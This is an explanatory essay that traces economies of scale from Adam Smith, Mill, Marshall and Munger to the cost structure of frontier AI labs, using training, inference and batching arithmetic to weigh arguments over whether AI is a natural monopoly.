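# Economies of scale as a mental model for compute concentration and frontier AI labs

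## What economies of scale are, and how they became a mental model

A producer has economies of scale when the average cost of its product falls as it makes more, with technology held constant. The idea comes from the classical economists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, who used it to explain why factories grew. Since the 1990s it has also circulated as a mental model, a simplified idea that people take from one field to understand situations in others. People now apply it to artificial intelligence, among other fields. Building a leading AI model costs a great deal and copying it costs almost nothing, so many people expect a few companies to end up with the market.

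### The cost formula

The simplest case has two kinds of cost. A fixed cost, F, does not change with the number of units: writing a textbook takes the same effort whether it sells a hundred copies or a million. The marginal cost, c, is the cost of producing one more unit, here the paper and printing of one more copy. A producer of q units spends F + cq in total. Dividing by q gives the average cost, or unit cost:

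AC(q) = F/q + c

Suppose the fixed cost F is $100 million and the marginal cost c is $1. At 10 million units, the fixed cost per unit is $10, so the unit cost is $11. At 100 million units it is $2, and at 1 billion it is $1.10. Each tenfold increase in output cuts the fixed cost per unit by 90% and leaves the marginal cost at $1. Going from 10 million to 100 million units therefore saves $9 a unit, going to 1 billion saves another 90 cents, and going to 10 billion would save another 9 cents.

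The same flattening shrinks a larger firm's cost advantage over a rival as both grow. A firm that makes 10 million units pays five and a half times as much per unit as a competitor that makes 100 million. If both firms increase their output tenfold, the smaller one pays less than twice as much per unit. If they do so again, it pays only about 9% more, a difference that a better product or a cheaper site might offset.

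Minimum efficient scale is the output beyond which further growth hardly lowers average cost. Because F/q never reaches zero, the definition needs a cutoff for how close unit cost must be to c. In the example, minimum efficient scale is 1 billion units if the cutoff is 10% above c, and 2 billion if it is 5%. With either cutoff, it depends on the ratio of F to c, so judging whether a market has room for several firms of efficient size requires knowing the marginal cost and the size of the market as well as the fixed cost. That judgment bears on whether the market is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it at lower total cost than two or more.

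The formula treats c as a constant, but growth can raise or lower it. Diseconomies of scale are increases in average cost as output grows. Suppose that coordinating a larger organisation adds 10 cents to the cost of every unit for each billion units of output. Average cost is then lowest at 1 billion units, where it is $1.20. At 10 billion units it is $2.01, the same as at 100 million.

### From the pin factory to Marshall

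The most famous example of economies of scale is about the cost of making each unit (c), not the fixed cost (F). In *Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a workshop where ten men shared the eighteen or so operations of making a pin. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, and another cut it. Together they made upwards of 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith reckoned that none of them, working alone and untrained, could have made twenty in a day, and perhaps not even one.

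That is a gain of at least 240-fold, and very little of it comes from spreading a fixed cost, since the workshop was poor and badly equipped. Smith gave three causes: workers become more dexterous, they lose no time switching tasks, and people who concentrate on one task invent machines for it. As an example of dexterity, he said that a blacksmith who had never made nails could make only two or three hundred bad ones in a day, while boys who had done no other work could each make more than 2,300.

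Smith's pin factory had only ten workers, though. Once each of the eighteen operations has its own worker, dividing the labour further gains little, so a factory of 180 people would not necessarily make pins more cheaply this way than one of eighteen. Smith also thought farming allowed far less division of labour, because ploughing, sowing and reaping happen in different seasons and the same man often does all of them. His evidence supports large savings at a modest size in some trades, but not further savings for very large firms.

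A producer needs enough customers to get these savings. Smith's third chapter, *That the Division of Labour is Limited* (online at Econlib), describes a specialist nailer in the Scottish Highlands who could make 300,000 nails a year but could not sell even a thousand, one day's work. Cheap transport widens the market. Six or eight men in a ship could carry as much between London and Edinburgh as fifty wagons with a hundred men and four hundred horses, so Smith expected industry to specialize first along coasts and rivers.

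Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed mechanical computers, studied factories half a century later and gave reasons for them to grow larger than the pin workshop. In a steel-pen works, one man could punch out blanks as fast as two could slit them and three could bend them. Six presses therefore kept everyone busy, as did twelve or eighteen, but any number in between left somebody partly idle. Real costs often change in steps like these, so the formula's smooth curve is an idealisation. The lace-net machines Babbage described come closer to that curve. They cost more than a thousand pounds each, and an owner who ran one for eight hours a day could not compete with the old methods. By running it around the clock, he spread the same capital over three times the hours and made a profit. Some economists would not count this as an economy of scale, because the plant ran for longer but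 did not get bigger.

John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), quoted Babbage at length on such indivisible inputs. A porter who must get up to admit the night shift loses the same rest whether he lets in one man or twenty. A resident mechanic is too expensive for a single loom but pays for himself once there are enough looms to fill his day. Mill concluded that enlarging a business is economical until every specialist is fully employed, which is close to the modern idea of minimum efficient scale. His general rule was that expenses "do not increase by any means proportionally to the quantity of business." In his example, if five or six companies shared London's letter post, each would have to send carriers into nearly every street and would need almost as large an establishment as the Post Office already had.

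Several companies supplied London's gas and water, and Mill thought this wasteful because it duplicated machinery and works, and pipes too unless the companies divided the territory. A single company could charge less and earn the same profit. Mill did not count on it doing so, but he did not think competition was holding prices down either: "Where competitors are so few, they always end by agreeing not to compete." He wanted the state to run such services itself or to hand each one to a single company on the best terms for the public. His argument about cost is nearly arithmetic, but "always" is a strong word for a claim about collusion that generalises from a handful of Victorian utilities.

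Mill also saw disadvantages in size. He observed that hired managers seldom give a business as much attention as an owner does, and that large firms neglect small savings because each one looks trivial. But a large firm can pay for abler managers and give them a share of the profits. Mill thought competition would settle which size was better in each trade, because where large and small firms compete freely, the one that produces more cheaply will undersell the other.

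In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall added the distinction that most helps people apply the idea carefully. Internal economies depend on a firm's own resources, organisation and management, while external economies depend on the general development of the industry, and small firms can share in them. For example, a printer in the American backwoods could buy type, ink and rollers from specialised trades that had grown up to serve printers everywhere. Marshall wrote that economies from the growth of knowledge depend chiefly on "the aggregate volume of production in the whole civilized world."

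One of his footnotes illustrates both kinds. An inventor was rumoured to have spent £300,000 on experiments with textile machinery, and charged a royalty of £1,000 on each of his combing machines. About 300 royalties would have repaid the outlay, and the more machines he sold, the smaller each machine's share of it became. This was an internal economy for the inventor. But any worsted manufacturer who could afford the £1,000 royalty could use the better machine without paying for the experiments, which was an external economy. So a fall in costs across an industry does not by itself favour the industry's largest firm.

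### Four ideas that look similar

Economies of scope are savings from making different products together. In Babbage's day, horn workers cut combs from the base of a cow's horn, lantern panes from the middle and knife handles from the tip, and boiled the core to get fat for soap. The saving comes from the variety of products, and would exist even if they made only a little of each.

A learning curve, also called an experience curve, is the fall in a firm's unit costs as it gains experience, measured by everything it has ever made rather than this year's output. Two factories of equal size can have different costs because one opened ten years earlier. A factory that halves its output loses economies of scale at once but keeps most of what its staff have learned.

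A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it, but doesn't lower its cost. For example, a telephone is more useful when the neighbours have one too, though their having one doesn't make it cheaper to produce.

Technical progress is the easiest to confuse with economies of scale, since both lower costs. With economies of scale, a firm moves along its cost curve as it produces more, whereas technical progress lowers the whole curve. Suppose a new method cuts the fixed cost in the earlier example from $100 million to $10 million. Unit cost falls from $11 to $2 for the firm that makes 10 million units, and from $2 to $1.10 for the firm that makes 100 million. The larger firm's cost advantage therefore shrinks from $9 a unit to 90 cents. Prices that fall year after year are thus poor evidence of economies of scale. Smith mixed the two when he counted the invention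 of machinery among the gains from dividing labour.

### Munger's talk and the lists that followed

The idea of economies of scale owes much of its popularity outside economics to the investor Charlie Munger, Warren Buffett's partner at the holding company Berkshire Hathaway. In *A Lesson on Elementary, Worldly Wisdom* (1994), Munger told business students at the University of Southern California to organize their experience using a "latticework of models" from many disciplines. He estimated that 80 or 90 models would supply about 90% of what they needed. He considered models from microeconomics less reliable than those from engineering or biology, but thought that "advantages of scale" had an enormous influence on which businesses succeed and which fail.

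Munger used the term much more broadly than the textbook definition, though some of his examples fit the formula well. A spherical tank twice as wide needs four times the steel but holds eight times the volume, so it takes half the steel per gallon. Network television advertising was a large fixed cost that Procter & Gamble could spread over a vast number of cans and bottles, and a small firm could not buy just a fraction of it. Munger also included the greater specialisation inside a big firm, which Smith had already described.

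The experience curve, which Munger named first, describes learning. Chain stores benefit partly from expert buyers and partly from purchasing power, but a supplier's discount lowers a chain's costs without reducing the resources anyone uses. Other items on his list concern customers instead of costs. A traveller in a remote place will pay 40 cents for Wrigley's gum rather than 30 cents for a brand he doesn't know. People also buy what they see others buying. Daily newspapers were Munger's example of a business that tends towards a single winner. Circulation attracts advertising, together they make a thicker paper, and readers drop the thinner one. By 1994 hardly any American city outside the very largest had two dailies. Munger's explanation doesn't involve printing costs and is closer to a network effect.

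Mixing these advantages together matters little to an investor, because any of them can protect a profit, but it matters much more to someone making a prediction, because they break down under different conditions. A purchasing discount lasts only as long as the supplier needs the buyer, and a newspaper's lead lasts only until advertisers find another way to reach its readers.

Munger also described the disadvantages of scale. Berkshire was the largest shareholder in a company whose magazine for business travellers lost to a narrower one, written only for corporate travel departments. His main complaint was bureaucracy. In a big organisation, people come to think a job is done once they have passed it to someone else, managers avoid interfering in one another's areas, and unnecessary layers of management build up. Sears, Roebuck had a well-known name, billions of dollars and every advantage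 of size when Wal-Mart's founder had one shop in Bentonville, Arkansas, but it still lost heavily to Wal-Mart. Wal-Mart then became enormous itself, so the story shows that a lead in scale can be lost, not that it is better to stay small.

Munger also distinguished low costs from high profits in two other passages of the talk. When someone offered Berkshire's textile mill a loom that would do twice the work, Buffett hoped it would fail, because he meant to close the mill if it worked. Competition in cheap cloth would pass the whole saving on to buyers, so the owners would have spent more capital and gained nothing. But the owner of the only newspaper in Oshkosh would keep all the money saved by a better typesetting machine. Having few competitors does not guarantee high profits either. Munger reckoned that airlines had lost money for their shareholders in total since the Wright brothers,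 while nearly all the big cereal makers did well. John Stuart Mill had expected that a few rivals would always come to terms. Munger had seen some do so and others ruin one another, and he admitted that he had no good model for predicting which would happen.

Stripe Press now publishes the talk as the second of eleven in *Poor Charlie's Almanack*, but many readers will meet its ideas in a shorter form. James Clear's *Mental Models*, an online list that quotes Munger's remark about 80 or 90 models, includes "Economies of Scale" without explanation. Farnam Street's *Mental Models*, another popular list, has an entry on "Scale", but it is about how systems change as they grow. For example, a cook who bakes for four hundred needs different ovens as well as more flour. The entry treats neither large nor small as better in itself. The list's economics section covers specialisation and monopoly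 but has no entry for economies of scale. Someone who remembers only that bigger is cheaper can easily misapply the model, because spreading F does not lower the marginal cost and because size can also bring bureaucracy, as it did at Sears.

Munger warned the students against relying on just one or two models. "To the man with only a hammer, every problem looks like a nail," he said, and people with so few models will torture reality until it fits. He repeated the warning in a 2003 talk at Santa Barbara, which Farnam Street quotes along with advice to ask, when learning a model, under what conditions it will fail. For economies of scale, that means asking how large F is relative to cq, and whether rivals can get the same saving without the same size.

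Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to develop and run AI models. Training is the computation that produces a model, and a developer pays for it once per model. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and the developer pays for it with each request. A frontier developer is a company whose models are among the most capable available. On the simplest reading, the cost of training is such a company's F, and the cost of inference per request is its c.

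## Which costs in frontier AI fall as output grows

That reading, with training as F and inference as c, is close to the one economists use. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) examine foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many jobs. They describe a large fixed cost for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Adapting the model to each new use adds a smaller fixed cost, and running it has a low variable cost. They call this "a classical example of economies of scale." Research experiments and staff are also large costs, and these five costs behave differently as use grows.

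| Cost | What it pays for | Does it grow with use? |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | The computation that produces a released model | No, but it recurs with each new model |
| Research experiments | Trial runs, test data, models that never come out | No, the research budget sets it |
| Adaptation | Extra training for a particular use | Only with the number of different uses |
| Inference | Answering requests | Yes, with every request |
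| Staff | Researchers, engineers, sales and support | Hardly for research, partly for sales and support |

A hospital that adapts a model to its own treatment records can spread the cost of adaptation only over its own requests, however many people use the same model for other purposes. Korinek and Vipra expect adaptation to stay much cheaper than pre-training, partly because a company often already has the data it needs. Sharing one pre-trained model among all these uses is an economy of scope, which they expect to be very large.

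### Training costs since GPT-4

People often put the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about $100 million. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the final training run, which produced the released model, cost only $40 million. They count electricity and the value the chips lost during the run, assuming a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million, but OpenAI could have kept using it after the run.

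GPT-4's hardware cost rises to $90 million when experiments and failed attempts are included. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of development costs in the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, which implies that GPT-4 cost roughly $140 million to $190 million in total. The familiar figure is therefore probably too low for the whole project, although it is too high for the final run alone.

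Pay for research staff, including company shares, made up most of the rest, at 29% to 49% of development costs. OpenAI listed 25 contributors to GPT-3 and 284 to GPT-4. The number grew because the project was more ambitious, not because it had more users.

Cottier and colleagues also tracked 41 models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at their release. They found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9). At that rate, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. But growth has not been smooth. OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each generation of GPT, but GPT-5 broke that pattern, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing.

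The newest figures cover all of a company's compute, so they aren't directly comparable to the $40 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic started smaller and has grown faster. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, it spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

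### Experiments cost more than final runs

Only a small part of the development budget goes to the runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on development compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to final runs. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models.

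Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which let Denain and Wu check whether OpenAI was unusual. They estimated the compute used to train each company's released models and converted it to dollars using assumptions about chip rental prices and efficiency. Final runs took 22.6% of development compute spending at MiniMax, which spent $141 million, and 12.3% at Z.ai, which spent $216 million. These estimates are very uncertain. A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and that model could plausibly have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. But final runs were well under half of the spending at all three companies, even though OpenAI's budget was more than twenty times either of the others'.

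So F is several times the price of a training run. It also varies more between buyers than the price of a machine does, because each developer chooses how many experiments to run, and one that already knows which ideas work can skip many of them.

### What it costs to serve customers

Korinek and Vipra describe variable cost as "low", which is true of each request. They took OpenAI's late-2024 price for GPT-4o text, $1 per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), to be close to the cost of producing it. But the total is large when a company has about a billion users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between development and inference, after a year in which development had the larger share. If inference accounted for half of the $16 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2025, it cost about $8 billion, or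 $8 per user.

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of the compute went to research and development, with less than a third estimated to have gone to serving customers. On that estimate, the compute cost of serving customers was below $3 billion, or at most about 18 cents per dollar of revenue.

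These shares limit how far growth can lower the average cost. If development and inference cost the same, as they roughly did at OpenAI in 2025, doubling the number of requests with the same development budget would cut the average compute cost of a request by a quarter, and no amount of growth could cut it by more than half. At Anthropic, if everything except serving is a fixed cost, doubling the number of requests would cut the average cost by at least a third.

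Development costs recur, however. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that models less than six months old earned more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. A textbook can sell for years after its author finishes writing, but Anthropic has to pay for a new model before the last one is a year old. For such a company, it makes more sense to treat F as a yearly expense than as an entry fee.

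Anthropic's accounts give mixed evidence of economies of scale. Lorica reports that its revenue per dollar of compute, including training, rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, which is only about $1.70 per dollar when divided by the nearly $10 billion of compute, although the company had grown by 45% in three months. The ratio also depends on prices and model efficiency, so even a steady rise would not have isolated the effect of size. Lorica also reports that revenue per employee more than quadrupled in a year, to over $6.6 million, which suggests that Anthropic can serve many more customers without hiring staff in proportion.

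Inference costs also vary less with usage in practice than in the formula, because developers reserve chips years ahead and must pay for them whether or not they are used. Anthropic's compute commitments total roughly $800 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these commitments would squeeze the company's margins if demand slowed, since its customers can leave at any time.

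### Why full chips are cheaper

Inference has its own economy of scale, which lowers c. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch the model's parameters, the billions of numbers learned in training, from memory. Fetching them takes much longer than the arithmetic for one request. Batching lets the chip fetch each parameter once and use it for several requests at once.

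Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, gives a sense of how much this saves. It can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, the figure Denain and Wu use in their estimates, and Nvidia lists its memory speed as 3.35 trillion bytes a second. A parameter typically takes up two bytes, and each token needs about two operations per parameter. In the time it takes to fetch one parameter, the chip could do about 590 operations, enough for 295 requests. A single request therefore leaves more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

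Suppose a company rents an H100 for $2 an hour, a price within the range Denain and Wu assume, and runs a model with 20 billion parameters. If it handles one request at a time, it pays about $6.60 per million tokens. With ten requests at once, the cost falls to 66 cents, and with 295 it falls to about 2 cents. At that point the chip is fully used, so more requests need more chips and the cost per token stops falling.

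Real systems fall short of this ideal. The chip must also fetch a separate record of each conversation, so batching saves less when conversations are long. Models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token need larger batches, perhaps thousands of requests, to keep the chips busy. A start-up with a few customers may struggle to fill a batch, particularly at night, while a service with millions of users can fill many. As in Smith's pin workshop, the saving is enormous, but a business of modest size can get nearly all of it.

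### When growth makes chips dearer

Growth can also raise costs if suppliers cannot keep up. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was heavy buying by OpenAI and Anthropic while supply was tight. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, a rival developer, up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre and part of another, possibly at well above the usual price. Munger's chain stores got discounts because their suppliers needed their business, but a shortage weakens that bargaining power because the buyer needs the supplier more.

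This is the reverse of Marshall's external economies. When the whole industry outgrows its suppliers, even a small developer that has not expanded pays more for its next rental. In the example above, a 30% rise in rental prices raises the cost per token by 30% at every batch size and also makes training more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the increase cancelled out roughly a year of that improvement for anyone renting at current prices. Developers that owned their chips or had signed long contracts were protected for a while.

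### Scaling laws are about quality

A scaling law is an observed relationship between the resources that go into training a model and how well the model performs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss L, a measure of its errors in predicting text, falls with training compute C approximately as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

provided that the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more data. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%.

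Economies of scale lower the cost of each unit as output grows, whereas a scaling law describes how a model improves with more training compute. The scaling law does not include the number of users or the cost of an answer. A developer that follows it raises F in the cost formula, which makes each unit more expensive unless output grows too. In the first example, the firm that made 1 billion units had a unit cost of $1.10. If it spends $1 billion instead of $100 million on development, its unit cost rises to $2, and it has to sell 10 billion units to get back to $1.10. A model with more parameters usually costs more to run as well, because the chip has to fetch more data and do more calculations for each token.

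The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "economies of scale" both for improving models with more compute and for spreading a model's cost over more users. The two effects reinforce each other because a better model may attract more users, whose payments help cover its higher fixed cost. Korinek and Vipra add that scaling laws make the investment less risky, because a developer can predict roughly how much a larger run will improve performance. But if extra compute stopped improving models, serving more people with an existing model would still spread its cost.

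### Most of the fall in prices is technical progress

Between March 2023 and November 2024, OpenAI released seven updates to GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra report that the updates cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92%, or about 4.5-fold a year, while more than tripling the model's speed and improving its answers.

Growth in output can explain only a little of this fall in price. Batching stops lowering costs once the chips are busy, and OpenAI probably had enough users to reach that point by 2023. Better chips account for perhaps 1.3-fold a year, based on the historical rate. Most of the remaining 3.5-fold probably comes from more efficient software and from small new models that match large old ones, though OpenAI may also have accepted thinner margins. A small developer can benefit from many of these improvements without matching a leader's output.

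Costs falling 4.5-fold a year offset a 30% rise in chip prices in about two months, but only for customers content with the same quality. Anthropic's customers have mostly moved to its newest models instead of buying old capabilities more cheaply, and the company's compute bill has kept rising.

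## Whether falling unit costs make AI a natural monopoly

Many people infer from these costs that AI will end up with one supplier, or very few. The economist William Baumol gave the idea of a natural monopoly its formal test in 1977. Let C(Q) be the total cost of producing a quantity Q. Cost is subadditive if

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2) whenever Q = Q1 + Q2

where Q1 and Q2 are both above zero. In other words, making the whole quantity in one firm costs less than splitting it between two, however they divide it.

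Textbooks often use a simpler condition. In OpenStax's *Regulating Natural Monopolies*, a natural monopoly arises when average cost keeps falling over the range of output that satisfies demand. Cost is then subadditive, because one large firm has a lower average cost than either of two smaller firms splitting the same output.

But cost can be subadditive even where average cost is rising. In the earlier example where coordination costs grew with the firm, average cost was lowest at 1 billion units. At 1.2 billion units, one firm spends $1.444 billion, while two equal firms together spend $1.472 billion because each pays the $100 million fixed cost. Two firms become cheaper only above about 1.4 billion units, so coordination costs can raise average cost somewhat without ending a natural monopoly.

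### The argument and its authors

The argument about AI has four steps:

1. Training a leading model is a large fixed cost.
2. Serving each further request is cheap.
3. One firm can therefore supply everyone at the lowest total cost.
4. The market will therefore end up with one firm, or very few.

Before ChatGPT existed, Berkeley law professor Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some machine-learning applications are natural monopolies. Narechania reasoned that the cost per query should keep falling as queries accumulate, and concluded that machine-learning applications "seem computationally subadditive." The argument applies mainly to applications with very high development and computing costs and strong network effects.

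Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, extended the analysis to the whole supply chain, which they divide into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. New applications appear constantly, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud computing they run on. Narechania and Sitaraman worry about a few entrenched companies at several layers as well as a single winner.

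Some economists have become more cautious about calling AI a natural monopoly. In 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals, Vipra and Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* said that the most capable models "will have a tendency towards natural monopoly." By November 2024, sixteen developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4. The version of the paper published in 2025 says that economies of scale and scope "may create a tendency" towards concentration and natural monopolies.

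Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, which attracted many entrants and lost money for years before a few survivors took over and earned monopoly profits. By this reasoning, fierce competition today isn't evidence against later concentration, so the prediction is hard to test until the market either consolidates or stays competitive.

The fourth step also needs more than low costs. Mill's gas and water companies duplicated one another's works and stayed in business because they did not undercut each other. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, use a ping-pong ball factory to explain what would drive firms out. If one factory can make all the balls the world wants and a rival builds a second, competition pushes the price down to marginal cost and neither owner recovers the cost of building, so anyone who foresees this will not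 build the second factory.

The number of firms depends on how hard they compete on price. In late 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought AI was close to all-out price competition, since observers reported that prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 look different because its low serving costs left a wide margin to pay for development.

### How much a second firm wastes

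Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, reject the natural-monopoly argument. They say that it depends on how large fixed costs are relative to the market, and that AI's fixed costs are relatively small. They suppose that training a model like GPT-5 costs $1 billion and that serving ChatGPT's users costs about $5 billion, and compare this with the $13 billion or more that OpenAI expected to earn in 2025. In their view, fixed costs on this scale do not keep competitors out.

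But they do not show that AI fails the formal test. If marginal cost c is constant, one firm with fixed cost F spends F + cQ to produce output Q, while two firms spend 2F + cQ between them. One firm is cheaper by F, however small F is and however large the market becomes. In Goldstein and Salib's numbers, one firm spends $6 billion and two spend $7 billion to serve the same customers. The ratio of fixed cost to total cost determines how much money the second firm wastes, here a sixth of what the single firm spends, but it doesn't affect whether AI meets the definition.

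By that definition, every novel and every piece of software is also a natural monopoly, yet few people would regulate novels on that basis. Narechania accepted a version of this point in 2022, noting that developing software costs little compared with building a power plant and a grid, so competition in software wastes less. Goldstein and Salib, on the other side of the debate, also accept that the size of the waste matters. They imagine a railway whose construction cost halves every eight months. They grant that one company would still serve everyone most efficiently, but argue that the loss from having two would soon be trivial.

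That waste is larger than $1 billion, because Goldstein and Salib's training figure leaves out experiments. If development and serving each cost OpenAI about $8 billion in compute in 2025, a second firm with an identical development programme would raise the total by half, from $16 billion to $24 billion. The extra $8 billion probably overstates the waste. A later developer can skip experiments that failed elsewhere, and two research teams may discover different things, whereas a second railway between the same two towns adds little new.

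The ratio does help show whether entry can be profitable. On Goldstein and Salib's figures, $13 billion of revenue leaves $8 billion after serving costs, enough for eight training runs at $1 billion each. If serving and development each cost $8 billion, the same revenue would not support even one developer. Goldstein and Salib attribute the industry's losses mostly to heavy investment in research and growth. But if a company must keep investing to retain its customers, that investment belongs in F. Both calculations also treat one company's revenue as the whole market, which understates the room for rivals.

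### Factories fill up, but models can be copied

Goldstein and Salib's second objection is that factories have limited capacity. Once the first ping-pong factory is full, somebody has to build another, and a new firm may be able to build it more cheaply than the incumbent. They cite airlines and power plants as industries that looked like natural monopolies and turned out not to be.

The objection works for factories because expansion repeats the fixed cost. If each factory costs F and can make K balls, supplying 2K balls takes two factories, whoever owns them. One firm with two factories spends 2F + 2cK, the same as two firms with one factory each, so cost is no longer subadditive at that output.

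A trained model doesn't fill up in this way, because a developer whose chips are busy can copy the model onto more chips without training it again. The cost of those chips grows with use, so it belongs mostly in c. An entrant would need both chips and a model of its own, unless it licensed one or used an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

A leading developer could still hit capacity limits that make its next chip cost more than its last. It might run short of electricity at its sites, or have to pay extra to rent computing power in a hurry, as Anthropic may have done with xAI. Two firms would be cheaper than one if these extra costs exceeded a second F. A shortage that raised prices for every buyer would not favor two firms, because both would pay the same high price.

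### Different products for different users

The formal test also assumes that the firms make the same product. Goldstein and Salib point out that some users find Claude's personality less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and that one model may be better at mathematics and another at code. Customers might pay for both models indefinitely, even if one is cheaper or better on average. Narechania also allowed for this, giving the example of two song recommenders, one that matches genres and another that matches lyrical themes.

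How much this weakens the argument depends on the cost of making models different. A developer can cheaply give one pre-trained model several personalities, so those differences do not require several firms. Differences that come from separate research programmes are harder for one company to reproduce. Some business customers may also want a second supplier in case the first fails or raises its prices.

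The evidence is ambiguous on how alike the models are. Korinek and Vipra concluded that the leading models were close substitutes, based on a public leaderboard where users compare two answers and pick the better one. In November 2024, the top model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth-ranked one. But a result near 50% means the models are interchangeable only if users can barely tell the answers apart. It could also arise if half of users strongly prefer one model and half the other.

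A study for RAND, an American policy research institute, made sameness one of its criteria. Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024), in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, first drew up general criteria for a natural monopoly, then described how developers make foundation models, adapted the criteria to that process and applied them to the market as it stood. They considered pre-trained models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, and used five criteria:

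- product homogeneity, meaning that buyers see the products as the same
- economies of scale
- sunk costs, which a firm cannot get back if it leaves the market
- network effects
- economies of scope

The sunk-cost criterion accounts for whether spending can be recovered, which the cost formula does not. A developer that gives up can rent out or sell its chips, but it can't recover what it spent training a model that newer ones have overtaken. Two developers with the same F may therefore take very different risks, depending on how much of it they spent on reusable hardware.

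The RAND study counted compute, training data and research as fixed costs, and treated inference as a less significant variable cost. That view of inference is out of date, since inference took about half of OpenAI's compute by 2025. When inference makes up more of the total cost, a second firm that duplicates the development work raises the cost of supplying the market by a smaller proportion.

### How many firms can survive

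A market can be too small for ten developers and still have room for four. Suppose that customers spend S a year on AI, that n firms share this equally, and that each keeps a fraction m of its revenue after paying to serve its customers. This fraction is the gross margin. Each firm then has mS/n left to pay its yearly fixed cost F, so it can survive only if mS/n is at least F. Rearranging gives

n ≤ mS/F

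| Market size (S) | Gross margin (m) | Fixed cost per firm (F) | Most firms that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 50% | $10 billion | 5 |
| $200 billion | 50% | $10 billion | 10 |
| $200 billion | 50% | $30 billion | 3 |
| $100 billion | 20% | $10 billion | 2 |

A market that supports five firms can support ten if it doubles in size while fixed costs stay the same, but only three if fixed costs triple as it doubles. Korinek and Vipra write that rising investment reduces the number of firms a market of a given size can support, while better models enlarge the market. They do not know whether investment or the market will grow faster.

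Rising costs may have contributed to the departures of 2024, when larger companies absorbed much of Inflection, Adept and Character.ai. Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founders and most of its staff alongside a $650 million licensing deal. But xAI reached the top three on the leaderboard within 17 months of its founding, so entry was still possible for an owner willing to spend enough.

The formula assumes that every firm has the same costs and an equal share of the market. In the first row of the table, a firm needs 20% of the market to cover its fixed cost, so if one company held half, only two others could survive. The formula also assumes that firms pay for development out of current AI sales. But Google can use its advertising profits, and investors may cover a start-up's losses for years in the hope of later profits, so for a time the market can support more firms than the formula predicts.

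The margin is also unlikely to stay at 50% as the number of firms changes. In the standard Cournot model, firms compete by choosing how much to produce. If total customer spending is fixed and the firms are identical, the gross margin is 1/n. Substituting this for m gives n² ≤ S/F, so a $100 billion market with a fixed cost of $10 billion supports three firms instead of five. The market would have to reach $360 billion to support six.

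### Why a bigger market may not bring more firms

Growth in demand is often expected to weaken a natural monopoly. Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations*, a blog post, explains that natural monopoly is more likely in small markets and that growing demand or new technology can end it. This reasoning assumes that technology sets the fixed cost, F, as it does the price of a factory.

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton distinguished exogenous sunk costs, which a firm must pay to enter a market, from endogenous sunk costs, which it chooses to pay to make its product more attractive. The main examples of endogenous sunk costs are advertising and research. When a market doubles in size, winning an extra 1% of it brings in twice as much money, so firms have reason to spend more on quality. Their rivals must then match the spending or lose customers.

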